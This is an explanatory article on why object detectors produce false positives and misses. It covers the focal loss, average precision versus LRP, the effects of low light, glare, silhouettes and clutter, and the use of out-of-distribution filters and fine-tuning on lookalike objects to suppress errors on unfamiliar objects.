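Here p_t is the probability the detector gives to the correct answer, so it equals p for an object and 1 − p for background. Lin and colleagues got their best results with γ = 2. The table shows the effect on an invented image in which the detector is nearly right about the background but has missed the objects.

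| Candidates | Number | Score | Total cross-entropy | Total focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100,000 | 0.05 | 5,129 | 13 |
| On objects | 100 | 0.10 | 230 | 187 |

The focal loss also emphasizes confident false positives far more than cross-entropy does. Under cross-entropy, a background region that scores 0.90 contributes as much loss as 45 background regions that score 0.05, while under the focal loss it contributes as much as about 14,500 of them. A mop that resembles a person could therefore strongly influence training if mops appear in the training images.

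The focal loss's emphasis on large errors also magnifies labelling mistakes. Lin and colleagues note that this is the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of examples with large errors. Experts who checked 600 COCO images for Penquitt and colleagues estimated that the original labels missed 13 per cent of visible objects. If a detector gives one of those objects a high score, the focal loss penalises the correct detection as a serious error.

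Scores trained with the focal loss no longer estimate the chance of being right. For a kind of region that shows a person 90 per cent of the time, cross-entropy is lowest at a score of 0.90, but the focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at 0.69. A 60 per cent chance gives 0.54, and a 10 per cent chance gives 0.31. The focal loss pulls all of these scores towards 0.5. An operator who reads 0.69 as a 69 per cent chance will therefore be too cautious about the first kind of region. Lin and colleagues also gave background three times the weight of objects, which lowers the 0.69 to 0.60.

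Older methods select background examples instead of reweighting them. Two-stage detectors often train on about three background regions for each object. Discarding the other background regions can inflate scores. If a pattern occurs on 10 objects and 90 patches of background, the right score is 0.10. If training keeps all the objects but only a random thirtieth of the background patches, the network trains on 10 objects and 3 patches, and the score that best fits the training data is 0.77.

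Hard-negative mining selects the background regions with the highest loss, mostly the current false positives, instead of choosing regions at random. A related method, which keeps only the hardest examples, whether object or background, reached an AP of 32.8 in Lin and colleagues' tests, against 36.0 for the focal loss. The focal loss's higher AP indicates better ranking overall, but AP doesn't measure how many false positives either method would produce at a working threshold.

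There is more direct evidence for adding empty images, which contain no labelled objects. *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) trained two YOLO models to find litter in rivers, with empty images making up between 0 and 40 per cent of the data. False positives were fewest at 20 per cent, at about 340 for the small model and 360 for the larger one:

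| Model | Empty images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-n | 0% | 0.551 | 0.508 |
| YOLOv8-n | 20% | 0.704 | 0.582 |
| YOLOv11-m | 0% | 0.491 | 0.529 |
| YOLOv11-m | 20% | 0.704 | 0.630 |

Above 20 per cent, recall fell and false positives rose again. The test sets also gained up to 393 empty images, and the detector could produce false positives on each one, which may account for part of the later rise. The added images can't account for the higher precision at 20 per cent or for the lower recall, since an empty image contains no objects to miss.

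The best proportion of empty images will differ elsewhere, and the gains were uneven even here. The larger model found 60 per cent of natural debris when trained without empty images and 48 per cent when trained with them. Empty images also help only with the kinds of background they show. Fine-tuning on known lookalikes is a more targeted version of the same idea. Both methods teach the detector that particular patterns are background, but not that some patterns are impossible to judge.

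### Why average precision rewards guessing

Benchmarks that use average precision (AP) do not favour detectors that abstain, although a different metric could. In the earlier example with three people, the detector found A and B, reported a coat as a person and misplaced its box for C, which gave an AP of 0.56. The next table adds guesses with lower confidence scores than these four detections.

| Extra detections | AP |
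|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| 100 false positives | 0.56 |
| 1 false positive, then a correct box for C | 0.72 |
| 100 false positives, then a correct box for C | 0.57 |

Adding low-ranked guesses can't reduce AP, because precision at each point in the list depends only on the detections up to that point. If all the new guesses are wrong, recall doesn't increase and the area under the curve stays the same. If one is right, the curve extends to higher recall and the area grows. In the last row, the detector has made 102 false positives to find three people, and its AP is still higher than before.

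Removing the lowest-ranked detections, as a threshold does, never raises AP if the number of detections is within the benchmark's limit, which is 100 per image on COCO. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) plotted AP against the operating threshold for five detectors, and AP was highest at a threshold of zero for all five.

AP also does not measure whether a detector is uncertain about the same inputs as people. Across the detectors and datasets that Penquitt and colleagues tested, AP had effectively no correlation (−0.02) with the distance between detectors' outputs and human votes.

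### Measuring errors at a chosen threshold

Kuzucu and colleagues measure accuracy with the Localisation-Recall-Precision error (LRP), which evaluates only the detections that remain after thresholding:

LRP = (N_FP + N_FN + total localisation error) / (N_FP + N_FN + N_TP).

The three counts are false positives, false negatives and true positives. Each true positive also adds a localisation error, from 0 for a perfect box to 1 for a box that only just matches. With the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, this error is (1 − IoU) / 0.5. Lower LRP is better, and a detector that reports nothing scores 1 if there were any objects to detect.

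In the example, a threshold of 0.5 keeps the boxes for A and B and the coat. Person C is a miss, and the two correct boxes have localisation errors of 0.36 and 0.80, so

LRP = (1 + 1 + 1.16) / 4 = 0.79.

Accepting the misplaced box as well raises LRP to 0.83. Accepting 100 more false positives and then a correct box for C (IoU 0.60) raises it to 0.99, although the same change improved AP.

LRP therefore penalises indiscriminate guessing, but it doesn't recognise abstention. If the detector stays silent about a real person, LRP counts a miss, even if no one could have identified the person from the image. It also sets its own standard for when a guess is worthwhile. For a detector with an LRP of L over many objects, reporting one more doubtful region lowers the expected error if the chance of being right exceeds

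(1 − L) / ((1 − L) + (1 − E)),

where E is the localisation error if the detection is right. With L = 0.8 and E = 0.5, the required chance is 0.29. With L = 0.4 and E = 0.2, it is 0.43. A worse detector can thus improve its LRP with weaker guesses. A rational rule for abstaining would depend instead on the costs of a false alarm, a miss and a referral to a person.

### When users can choose the threshold themselves

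AP is meant to measure ranking and leaves the threshold to the user, which is reasonable for comparing general-purpose detectors. A wildlife researcher who will check every picture may want a low threshold, while a security guard may want a high one, so a benchmark that imposed either would suit only one of them. When Penquitt and colleagues compare methods for finding label errors, they likewise report AP for the quality of each ranking and, separately, F1, which combines precision and recall at one threshold.

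The defence fails when the user needs only one part of the ranking. In a test with ten people, a detector P that reports five of them and nothing else has an AP of 0.50. A detector Q that ranks three false positives above all ten people has an AP of 10/13 ≈ 0.77. A user who can't tolerate false alarms gets five people from P and none from Q, because any threshold that removes Q's false positives also removes everything below them. LRP also favours Q, because it counts a false positive and a miss as equally bad. With perfect boxes and each detector at its best threshold, Q's LRP error is 0.23 and P's is 0.50.

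A single AP figure also doesn't show how often a detector reports a target in images that contain none. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* measured this on forest images without people. At the chosen threshold, OmDet-Turbo reported a person in 43 per cent of the images, Grounding DINO in 27 per cent and OWLv2 in none.

Finally, users can choose a good threshold only if they have labelled images that resemble what the camera will record. Test results can be misleading when the test images are too similar to the training images. In the river study, YOLOv8-n had a precision of 0.970 when frames were split at random, so that near-identical views of the same scene could appear in both training and test data. Precision fell to 0.551 when each group of similar frames was kept entirely in one set or the other. An operator who relied on the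 first test would expect 3 false positives in every 100 detections but would get about 45 on unfamiliar stretches of footage.

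## What shadows, low light and clutter do to a detector

A threshold that works on daytime footage may not work on footage from the same camera at dusk. Darkness, shadow and clutter change the pixels in different ways and lead to different errors. Recent tests suggest that darkness mostly makes detectors miss people, while glare can multiply false positives. There is much less evidence on shadows.

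### What darkness does to the pixels

Each pixel in a camera counts photons, which arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, its count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next.

Suppose by day a wall sends 10,000 photons to each pixel during an exposure, and a jacket in front of it sends 5 per cent fewer. The jacket differs from the wall by 500 photons, five times the random variation of about 100. At dusk, with 4 per cent of that light, the wall sends 400 photons and the jacket 380. The difference of 20 photons is no larger than the random variation. The camera's electronics add further noise, some of which doesn't decrease as the light dims.

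The early layers of a detector respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, so in a dim image they respond to noise as well as to edges. Outlines break up and match the network's learned patterns less well. Kang and colleagues found that the magnitudes of a network's features tend to shrink on unfamiliar images, which would make a detector more likely to predict background. If that happens in dim images, misses should increase more than false positives.

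A longer exposure gathers more light, but it blurs anything that moves. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in a fifteenth of a second. If that person is 1.7 metres tall and appears 100 pixels tall in the image, the movement spreads each vertical edge over about 6 pixels.

### Most errors in the dark are misses

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) measured how three detectors miss more people as images get darker. They trained the detectors on ordinary drone images, then darkened the test images to three levels, adding noise and a slight blue tint. Each detector kept the threshold that had worked best on ordinary images. The table gives recall on SARD, a set of staged rescue scenes with 1,097 people in the test images.

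| Light remaining | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.879 | 0.891 | 0.888 |
| 33% | 0.419 | 0.184 | 0.260 |
| 13% | 0.077 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| 4.5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The darkest level corresponds to a dim dusk, not full night. Average precision was also close to zero at that level, so a lower threshold would not have recovered the missing people. Motion blur did less damage on these images. A 16-pixel smear left recall between 0.33 and 0.48.

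On 300 real night images from VisDrone, another drone dataset, the YOLOv11 model found 2 of 759 people. Darkness may not account for all the misses, because the model was trained on images of staged rescues and the VisDrone images show artificially lit city scenes. Vinaykumar and Kamasani note that a matching test on daytime VisDrone images would separate the effect of darkness from the effect of the change in scene.

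Their low-light results cover missed people but not false positives. *MobileOcc* (2025), which introduces a dataset for mobile robots, reports both, based on a manual check of detections in 300 frames from crowded, uncrowded and night-time scenes. At night, recall fell but precision stayed high, and misses outnumbered false positives.

High precision on a street doesn't guarantee few false alarms on a security camera. Suppose a detector produces one false positive an hour in both places. If it also correctly reports 99 people an hour on the street, its precision there is 0.99. If the camera watches a locked, empty yard, all of the detector's reports are wrong.

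Poor images can also increase false positives indirectly, if the operator lowers the threshold to recover missed people. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) ran a small YOLO model on photographs of people from COCO after degrading them in 17 ways, including noise, blur and lower contrast. The threshold that best balanced precision and recall was 0.27 on the original photographs, 0.11 with one common kind of noise and 0.05 with heavy pixelation.

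Across all these conditions, switching from a single threshold to the best one for each condition raised recall from 0.512 to 0.565, but it also more than doubled false positives, from 0.148 to 0.324 per image. How strongly a condition affected recall correlated only moderately (0.52) with how strongly it affected false positives, so an operator can't infer one from the other.

Becker and colleagues also measured how far a vehicle detector's behaviour across thresholds in real driving footage differed from its behaviour on a clear day. Rain, snow and cloud by day gave distances of 0.41 to 0.50, close to the 0.44 between two samples of the same condition. Clear, rainy and snowy nights gave 1.77 to 2.36. A new threshold can't recover vehicles that the detector no longer ranks above background, and choosing one for each of those conditions improved the balance of precision and recall by at most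 0.014.

### Infrared lamps and glare

Many cameras switch to infrared at night and light the scene with their own lamp, which makes nearby objects visible but leaves distant ones dark. *ShadowWolf* (2025), a study of wolves in camera-trap images, found that detection was generally better on 334 night images than on 806 daytime ones. The researchers had expected the opposite. They attribute the result to the lamp, which reaches only about 15 metres, so the distant wolves that were hard to detect by day were mostly missing from the night images. The higher score is therefore weak evidence on whether infrared images are easier to interpret at the same distance.

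Glare causes different errors than shadows and low light do. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani added strong simulated sun glints to SARD's 862 test images, Faster R-CNN's false positives rose from 33 to 655, or about three for every four images. Its precision fell from 0.967 to 0.513, and its recall from 0.879 to 0.629.

A likely reason is that glints create sharp, bright shapes and erase the texture inside them by pushing pixels to their maximum value. Headlights on a wet road create similar patches, but the experiment simulated only sunlight on water, so the size of the increase may differ for headlights.

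### Whether brightening the image helps

Software can brighten a dark image by multiplying every pixel value, but this scales the noise along with the signal. Multiplying the dusk values in the earlier example by 25 restores the 500-unit difference between the jacket and the wall, but it also raises the random variation to 500 units, compared with 100 by day.

Averaging a block of nine neighbouring pixels reduces random noise to a third of that in a single pixel. But averaging also removes detail, and a distant figure eight pixels tall has little detail to lose. A network trained to restore dark images can do better by using patterns learned from other photographs. However, it can't recover information that never reached the sensor, and an edge that it fills in wrongly may resemble part of a person.

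Brightening may still help a detector trained only on daylight images, because it brings pixel values back into the range the detector was trained on. How much it helps depends on why the detector failed. Vinaykumar and Kamasani don't know whether the lower brightness, the noise or the blue tint caused the collapse in recall, and propose varying them separately at equal average brightness. If the noise was responsible, brightening would do little.

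Before neural networks became standard, many detectors used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which in effect brighten dark areas because they record the direction and relative strength of edges in each small patch. *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2012) introduced a way to turn these features back into pictures. For a photograph of a man standing in a dark room, the reconstruction showed a wall, a lamp post and a chair that were invisible to the eye in the original.

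In this case the faint structure was real, but the same amplification also makes background clutter more prominent and gives a detector more edges to mistake for an object. Amplifying weak edges does not directly distinguish a dim chair from a chance pattern in the noise.

### Shadows and silhouettes

In a silhouette, the outline survives while the detail inside it disappears. Suppose a coat hangs in front of a bright window, in an image where brightness runs from 0 to 255. The window has a brightness of 200 and the coat about 10, with folds that vary by 2 in either direction. If noise varies by 3, it hides the folds, but brightness still changes by about 190 at the outline.

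The lost detail may have been the best evidence that the coat was empty. Suppose the outline alone gives "person" a logit of 2.2, and in good light the limp sleeves and visible hook subtract 3.0, leaving a logit of −0.8 and a score of 0.31. Against the window, the sleeves and hook no longer lower the logit, so the score rises to 0.90 even though the image contains less information.

A detector can also mistake a shadow on a wall or pavement for a person, because the shadow may have a person's outline. A shadow falling across an object can add an edge that the object doesn't have or hide one that it does. When darkness weakens the outline too, the detector loses evidence for "person" as well as evidence against it, and a miss becomes more likely. Silhouettes are therefore more likely to cause false positives than evenly dark scenes.

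The HOG reconstructions support part of this account. Vondrick and colleagues looked at some of the most confident false positives of the deformable parts model, a leading detector of the time. The errors made little sense in the original photographs, where the detector had found a car in a lake, people in cherries and chairs in buses. In the reconstructions, all the false positives looked like the objects the detector had reported. The features had kept a pattern of edges that fitted the class and dropped the details that would have ruled it out.

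HOG features were fixed by design, so Vondrick and colleagues concluded that more training data or a better learning method would be unlikely to remove these errors. That conclusion doesn't directly apply to a modern network, which can learn to keep such details. The silhouette problem remains, because no feature can respond to a sleeve that the camera didn't record.

There is little controlled evidence on how often shadows, mannequins, posters or reflections cause false positives in current detectors. Much of the argument that they do is based on how detectors work and on anecdotes such as the alert at Kenwood High School. A single incident can't show how much the lighting, the shape of the hand or the packet contributed. A direct test would be to film the same empty scene with and without a shadow and count false positives at a fixed threshold.

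Unlike with shadows, more light may not help a detector tell mannequins and posters from people. A well-lit poster of a person has the right outline, texture and colours. Its flatness or frame often distinguishes it from a real person, but the frame may lie outside the detector's bounding box.

### How clutter combines into an object

Bounding boxes are rectangular and most objects aren't, so nearly every box contains parts of other things. The detector also computes its features over windows that extend beyond the box. In a crowded storeroom, a round lamp, a jacket hanging below it and two table legs below that might each produce a feature that usually comes from a person. The detector may then add these features together as though they came from one object.

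Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested how added objects affect detections in the rest of an image. They cut an object out of one COCO photograph and pasted it into another at many positions. In a living room scene, the detector missed a pasted elephant at some positions and labelled it a "chair" at one. It also stopped detecting other objects in the room or assigned them a different class.

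The pasted objects also produced new false positives. After Rosenfeld and colleagues added a keyboard to a picture of hot dogs, one of the strongest detectors then available labelled part of a hot dog as a doughnut, the still-visible part of a small sign as a book, and the area under the table as a couch. In another picture, adding a bear caused false detections of a kite, a knife and a mobile phone at different positions. All of these detections passed a threshold of 0.5.

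To measure how common such changes were, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels and compared the detections at each position with those in the original image. They counted a position as affected if the average overlap between matched boxes fell below 0.5. About 21 per cent of positions were affected, but only 4.5 per cent when they excluded positions where the pasted object covered any part of an originally detected box. Much of the effect therefore came from objects covering one another, as happens in ordinary clutter, but a small part occurred even when the pasted object covered none of the original boxes.

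These percentages combine lost, moved, relabelled and extra boxes, so they aren't false positive rates. Pasting also leaves unnaturally sharp borders, which may have confused the detectors. Copying an object to another place in the same photograph led to similar errors, such as a detector labelling a cow's foot near a television a "remote". These errors make strange pairings such as elephants and sofas a less likely explanation, but the copies had unnaturally sharp borders too.

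A pasted object can affect other boxes through non-maximum suppression (NMS). If the object hides something that the detector used to find, the box for the hidden thing disappears and no longer suppresses weaker boxes that overlap it. One of those boxes may then appear in the results.

### How surroundings raise the score

An object's surroundings can help a detector identify it. Suppose a person is twice as likely as any other upright object to appear as a particular blurred shape. If half the upright objects on a pavement are people, the chance that this shape is a person is 2/3. If only one in twenty upright objects in a field is a person, the odds are 2 to 19, or a chance of about 0.10. A detector that ignored this difference would make more errors.

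Detectors have problems when a setting contains a different mix of objects in use than it did in training. A detector that has learned to expect people on pavements may still score upright shapes at about 0.67 for "person" on a pavement lined with bollards, where the chance that such a shape is a person is far lower.

Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, measured how often detectors rely on pixels outside the bounding box. For each detection, they searched for a minimal set of pixels that still produced it with the rest of the image masked. They used COCO images where the detector found exactly one object. At least part of the minimal set lay outside the box for 62 per cent of YOLO detections, 63 per cent of RT-DETR detections and about 75 per cent of Faster R-CNN detections. The Faster R-CNN figure is the least certain, because it comes from the fewest images and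 its published breakdown adds up to about 106 per cent.

Low-scoring detections relied on pixels outside the box more often. For YOLO, the set extended outside the box for 87 per cent of detections scoring between 0.25 and 0.40, and for 55 per cent of those scoring above 0.85. For the highest-scoring detections, an average of 94 per cent of the set lay inside the box, so many of the sets that crossed the edge did so only slightly.

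One would expect this pattern if detectors rely on the surroundings when the object itself provides little evidence, as in poor light. It could also arise because low-scoring objects may be smaller, which leaves fewer pixels inside their boxes, or because a largely masked photograph is itself an unfamiliar input. The figures also don't separate correct detections from false positives. They show that detectors normally use pixels outside the box, but not what share of errors this causes.

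Rosenfeld and colleagues investigated one error in which YOLOv3, an earlier YOLO model, had labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the box didn't change the label. When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". The cat's pixels stayed the same throughout, so the changes must have come from what surrounded them. The test used a single image, and blacked-out photographs aren't typical input, but few experiments isolate the cause of an error so clearly.

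### Lost information, missing training data or context

These results leave three explanations for errors in poor conditions: the image no longer contains enough information for a correct detection, the detector was trained on too few similar images, or it gives too much weight to the surroundings. More than one can apply to the same error, but experiments can partly separate them.

A detector can miss objects in moderate darkness even when the image still contains enough information to find them. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's tests on HERIDAL, a set of high-altitude images of wilderness, Faster R-CNN still found 45 per cent of people when a third of the light remained, while RT-DETR found none in the same images.

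Fine-tuning the SARD detectors on images with 33 or 13 per cent of the light improved recall at 4.5 per cent, a level absent from the training images. Recall rose from zero to 0.188 for YOLOv11, 0.121 for Faster R-CNN and 0.059 for RT-DETR, so some of the original failure was due to missing training data. The detectors still missed most people, perhaps because the simulated sensor had lost information or because the training was still inadequate.

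The improvement didn't carry over to real night images, where YOLOv11 found 4 of the 759 people after fine-tuning, up from 2. Across 24 other conditions, such as smoke and rain, fine-tuning raised average recall by 0.037 for Faster R-CNN but lowered it by 0.019 for YOLOv11 and 0.043 for RT-DETR.

Night-time data is often scarce. According to *NightSteps* (2026), only 3 of the 347 clips in JAAD, a video dataset for predicting whether pedestrians will cross the road, show night scenes, and PIE, a similar dataset, has none. Researchers working on pedestrian detection recognised the problem earlier and released NightOwls, a dataset of street video recorded at night, in 2018.

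A detector can also discard information that is present in the pixels. To test this, Vondrick and colleagues took about 5,000 image regions per class from the deformable parts model's top detections, about a fifth of them correct. They had 25 people judge each region using only an image reconstructed from the HOG features the detector uses. These viewers ranked cars about as well as the detector did and chairs and cats better. They did slightly worse on people, which Vondrick and colleagues suspect is because viewers tend to imagine people in abstract pictures. When shown the original photographs of the chair regions, viewers were almost perfect.

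The pixels therefore contained enough information for the right answer, but much of that information was missing from the reconstructions. Some of the loss may have come from the reconstruction method rather than from HOG. In a separate test with 20 classes, people identified objects from the best reconstructions only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance.

Overall contrast is a poor guide to how well a detector can still find objects. Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated smoke and dust that reduced contrast by almost the same amount. At the strongest level, YOLOv11 found 39 per cent of the people in SARD through smoke and 6 per cent through dust. The simulated dust was browner, patchier and grainier than the smoke, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

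The experiments on darkness and dust mainly measure how often detectors miss people. To find out why a detector reports someone who isn't there, researchers would need to vary one thing at a time in scenes without people. They could shine a lamp on the shape the detector mistook for a person, add similar empty night scenes to the training data, or keep the shape's pixels fixed and replace everything around it, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did with the cat.

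## Objects the detector was never trained on

When an object belongs to none of a detector's training classes, the detector can mistake it for a cow or a person, even in a sharp, well-lit image. Engineers can filter out such false detections afterwards or retrain the detector to make fewer of them. In recent tests, retraining removed more false detections than a common filter did. There is less evidence on how many unusual but real objects are missed with each method.

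### Why an unfamiliar object gets a familiar label

Training determines the boundary between two classes only where there are examples on both sides. If a detector has learned to tell cows from fences by the cows' large bodies and four legs, an elephant falls on the "cow" side, much as the mop in the earlier example fell on the "person" side. Hein and colleagues' proof about ReLU networks covers the extreme case of inputs far from all the training examples.

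Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) first formalized this problem as open-set object detection in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*. They trained Faster R-CNN on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and showed it a picture of an elephant, which is not one of those classes. It reported a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93. The detector's background class did not prevent either error.

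*Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) distinguishes known unknowns, which appear in the training images as background, from unknown unknowns, which don't appear there at all. A mop could be either, depending on whether the training images include one.

Some unfamiliar objects are much more likely than others to cause a false positive. In tests of several detectors by Montoya and colleagues, the detectors most often gave a familiar label to objects that resembled a training class, as a fox resembles a dog or a zebra resembles a horse. The detectors mostly ignored less similar objects, which fits Kang and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar inputs often move a network's output towards its default answer. Statues and mannequins are therefore probably a greater risk than wheelbarrows for a camera used to detect people.

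### Filters added after detection

An out-of-distribution filter leaves the detector unchanged but gives each detection a second score for how well it fits the training classes, and rejects detections that score too low. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes several such scores, including three common baselines.

The simplest score for flagging unfamiliar objects is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the highest probability that the detector gives to any class. It needs no extra computation, but it is close to the confidence score that the false positive already passed, so an elephant that scores 0.96 for "cow" would pass the MSP check too.

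The energy score uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards:

energy score = log(e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K)).

For a detector with only two classes, the difference looks like this:

| Logit for "cow" | Logit for "horse" | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 3.0 | 0.90 | 5.3 |
| 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 2.3 |
| −3.0 | −5.2 | 0.90 | −2.9 |

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) treats the three detections alike, while an energy threshold of 3 rejects the last two. The threshold helps only if objects from the training classes tend to have higher logits than other objects, which softmax training doesn't guarantee.

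The third method, k-nearest neighbours (KNN), compares features instead of scores. The engineer runs the detector on its training images and stores the features behind each detection. For a new detection, the filter measures the distance from its features to the k-th nearest stored set. If k is 10 and most horses lie within 0.4 of their tenth-nearest neighbour, the filter rejects a giraffe that lies 0.9 from its tenth-nearest neighbour, even if its "horse" score is high.

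To compare filters, researchers set each threshold so that 95 per cent of detections of familiar objects pass. FPR95 is the share of detections of unfamiliar objects that also pass. Lower is better, and a filter that scored detections at random would get 95 per cent. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) ran all three filters on the same Faster R-CNN models, using two training sets and two sets of unfamiliar images. FPR95 was 72 to 81 per cent for MSP, 56 to 60 per cent for energy and 39 to 61 per cent for KNN.

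When unfamiliar objects are rare, even a filter with a good FPR95 can remove more correct detections than false ones. Suppose a camera produces 10,000 correct detections of people and 100 false ones on unfamiliar objects. A filter with an FPR95 of 40 per cent removes 60 of the false detections and 500 of the correct ones.

FPR95 is calculated only from detections, so it also leaves out objects that the detector misses. Montoya and colleagues found that a Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes produced no detections in 59 per cent of the images in a standard test set. FPR95 results on that set therefore describe only the other 41 per cent.

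### Familiar objects in the "unfamiliar" test sets

The standard benchmark assumes that its unfamiliar images contain no objects from the training classes, so it counts every detection in them as an error. Wu, He and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* by running a separate detector, which recognises more than 500 categories, on a test set of 1,852 images. They found 220 objects from the training classes in 104 of the images.

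These made up 12.8 per cent of the objects detected in the set by a model trained on PASCAL VOC and 13.8 per cent for one trained on BDD-100K, a collection of driving scenes. Whenever a model correctly reported one of the cars and the filter rightly let it pass, the benchmark counted an error. The mislabelled images inflated FPR95 by 9.9 points for the PASCAL VOC model and 5.6 points for the BDD-100K model.

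Inflation of this size is what one would expect. If 13 per cent of the supposedly unfamiliar detections are familiar, and 95 per cent of those pass, a filter with a true FPR95 of 30 per cent will appear to have

0.13 × 95 + 0.87 × 30 ≈ 38 per cent.

Wu and colleagues' counts are estimates, because they used a detector for the checking, but Montoya and colleagues found the same problem when they inspected images by eye. The images contained people, parts of people and many dining tables. Annotators had labelled the spoons, glasses and food on the tables but not the tables themselves.

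Wu and colleagues estimate that 17 per cent of the BDD-100K test images and 9 per cent of the PASCAL VOC ones, which are supposed to contain only familiar objects, contain at least one unfamiliar object, such as a camel or a penguin. If a detector labels the camel "horse" and the filter rejects it, the benchmark counts this as rejecting a familiar object. The threshold then has to be looser to keep 95 per cent of the objects counted as familiar, so more unfamiliar objects get through.

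The familiar and unfamiliar images also come from different datasets, so a filter can score well by detecting differences in photographic style. Lee and colleagues tested for this by placing boxes on empty background. A filter that responds only to objects should score 50 on these boxes, which is chance level. The score of SAFE, which uses a small trained network, differed from 50 by up to 44 points. Its score on the ordinary test also fell by 28 points when the familiar objects came from the same dataset as the unfamiliar ones.

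### Fine-tuning on lookalikes

Wu and colleagues then tried to prevent the false detections instead of filtering them. For each training class, they used suggestions from a language model to choose similar categories outside the class list, and collected about 2,000 images of them. They used a second detector to help exclude images that contained objects from the training classes. They then fine-tuned YOLOv10 for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on these images and the original training set, treating every lookalike as background.

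For testing they built two new sets of 1,000 images each. The near set shows objects that resemble the training classes, and the far set shows dissimilar objects and plain backgrounds. They counted every detection that scored at least 0.25 as false. For models trained on BDD-100K, the counts on the near set were:

| Detector | Original | KNN filter only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
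| YOLOv10 | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2,576 | 1,302 | 394 | 207 |
| RT-DETR | 3,145 | 1,952 | 967 | 525 |

Fine-tuning alone removed 81 per cent of YOLOv10's false detections, compared with 48 per cent for the filter alone. On the far set, the count fell from 666 to 85 with fine-tuning and to 47 with fine-tuning and the filter together. In exchange, average precision (AP) on driving scenes fell by about one point, from about 26. The table is not a ranking of the three designs, because a score of 0.25 can mean different things in different detectors.

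Fine-tuning helped less for models trained on PASCAL VOC, reducing near-set detections from 946 to 326 for YOLOv10 and from 2,150 to 1,201 for Faster R-CNN.

Fine-tuning on a small number of images can also correct a recurring mistake. BDD-100K models often misclassified horses as pedestrians. Fine-tuning on 100 images of horses reduced the false pedestrians in the remaining horse images from more than 1,000 to about 300. In a separate test, 64 images removed over 60 per cent of all false detections on horses and 200 images removed over 80 per cent, but adding more images helped little. The operator of a camera that repeatedly falsely detects the same statue could try similar fine-tuning, though a model tuned to one site may do worse elsewhere.

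### Why the lookalikes help with other objects

None of the lookalike categories in the main experiment appeared in the test sets, so the detectors can't simply have memorised them. More likely, the lookalikes add training examples where the decision boundary was previously unconstrained. If training on mops makes the network rely more on arms or a face to find people, the same change lowers the person score for a broom or a coat stand.

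The Faster R-CNN experiment supports this explanation. Wu and colleagues froze the backbone, the part of the network that computes the basic features, and retrained only the later layers that propose and classify regions. False detections on the near set still fell by 85 per cent. The information needed to reject most of these objects must therefore have already been in the features, but the original training had not required the later layers to use it.

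Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured how well distances between features separated familiar from unfamiliar objects at different layers of Faster R-CNN. On PASCAL VOC, FPR95 was 37 per cent at the end of the backbone and 95 per cent, no better than chance, at the last layer before the logits.

Fine-tuning also seems to reduce reliance on the surroundings. Wu and colleagues mapped where YOLOv10's features were strongest. For many false "bird" detections, this was on green foliage rather than the object. After fine-tuning, the strongest features for correctly detected objects were more concentrated on the objects themselves. Ye and colleagues describe a similar problem in image classifiers, which can be overconfident about pictures of unfamiliar things because these often share backgrounds with the training images. The maps from Wu and colleagues cover selected examples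 and show only where features are strong, which is weaker evidence than changing the background and measuring the effect on the score.

With both fine-tuning and the filter, the model still mislabelled a white tiger cub as "cat", a monkey on grass as "bird", and a bear sculpture in clothes as "person".

### Whether the same methods suppress real objects

A detector that has learned to dismiss mannequins might also dismiss a person standing unusually still. Wu and colleagues checked small objects and objects that overlapped heavily with others, and found no noticeable drop in AP or recall. But they point out that the original model was already poor at both. Its AP was 2.8 on small objects and 6.6 on overlapping ones, so it could not have fallen far.

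Stable AP would be weak evidence that the model still detects real people. If fine-tuning lowered every score by a third, AP would not change because the scores would keep their order, but many real people could fall below the threshold of 0.25. The recall result is more useful, but it covers size and overlap, not unusual appearance. A better test would use the same threshold as for the false detections and count how many wheelchair users, people in costume and people lying on the ground the model still detects.

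There are signs of a trade-off between reducing near-set detections and preserving AP. In a smaller experiment, Wu and colleagues varied how closely the lookalikes resembled the training classes, judging similarity by the category names. The closest categories reduced near-set detections from 770 to 143 and AP from 26.3 to 24.6. The most distant ones reduced detections to 226 and AP to 25.2.

A change to Faster R-CNN had a clearer drawback. The standard version does not use the background probability at the last step, so a box can pass a threshold of 0.25 with "person" at 0.30 and background at 0.60. Wu and colleagues discarded every box for which background was the most probable class. On BDD-100K, precision rose from 0.61 to 0.76 and recall fell from 0.72 to 0.64. Most of the discarded boxes were false positives, but a few were real objects. These objects tended to be small, partly hidden,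 near the edge of the image or in difficult light, conditions that could also apply to an intruder at night.

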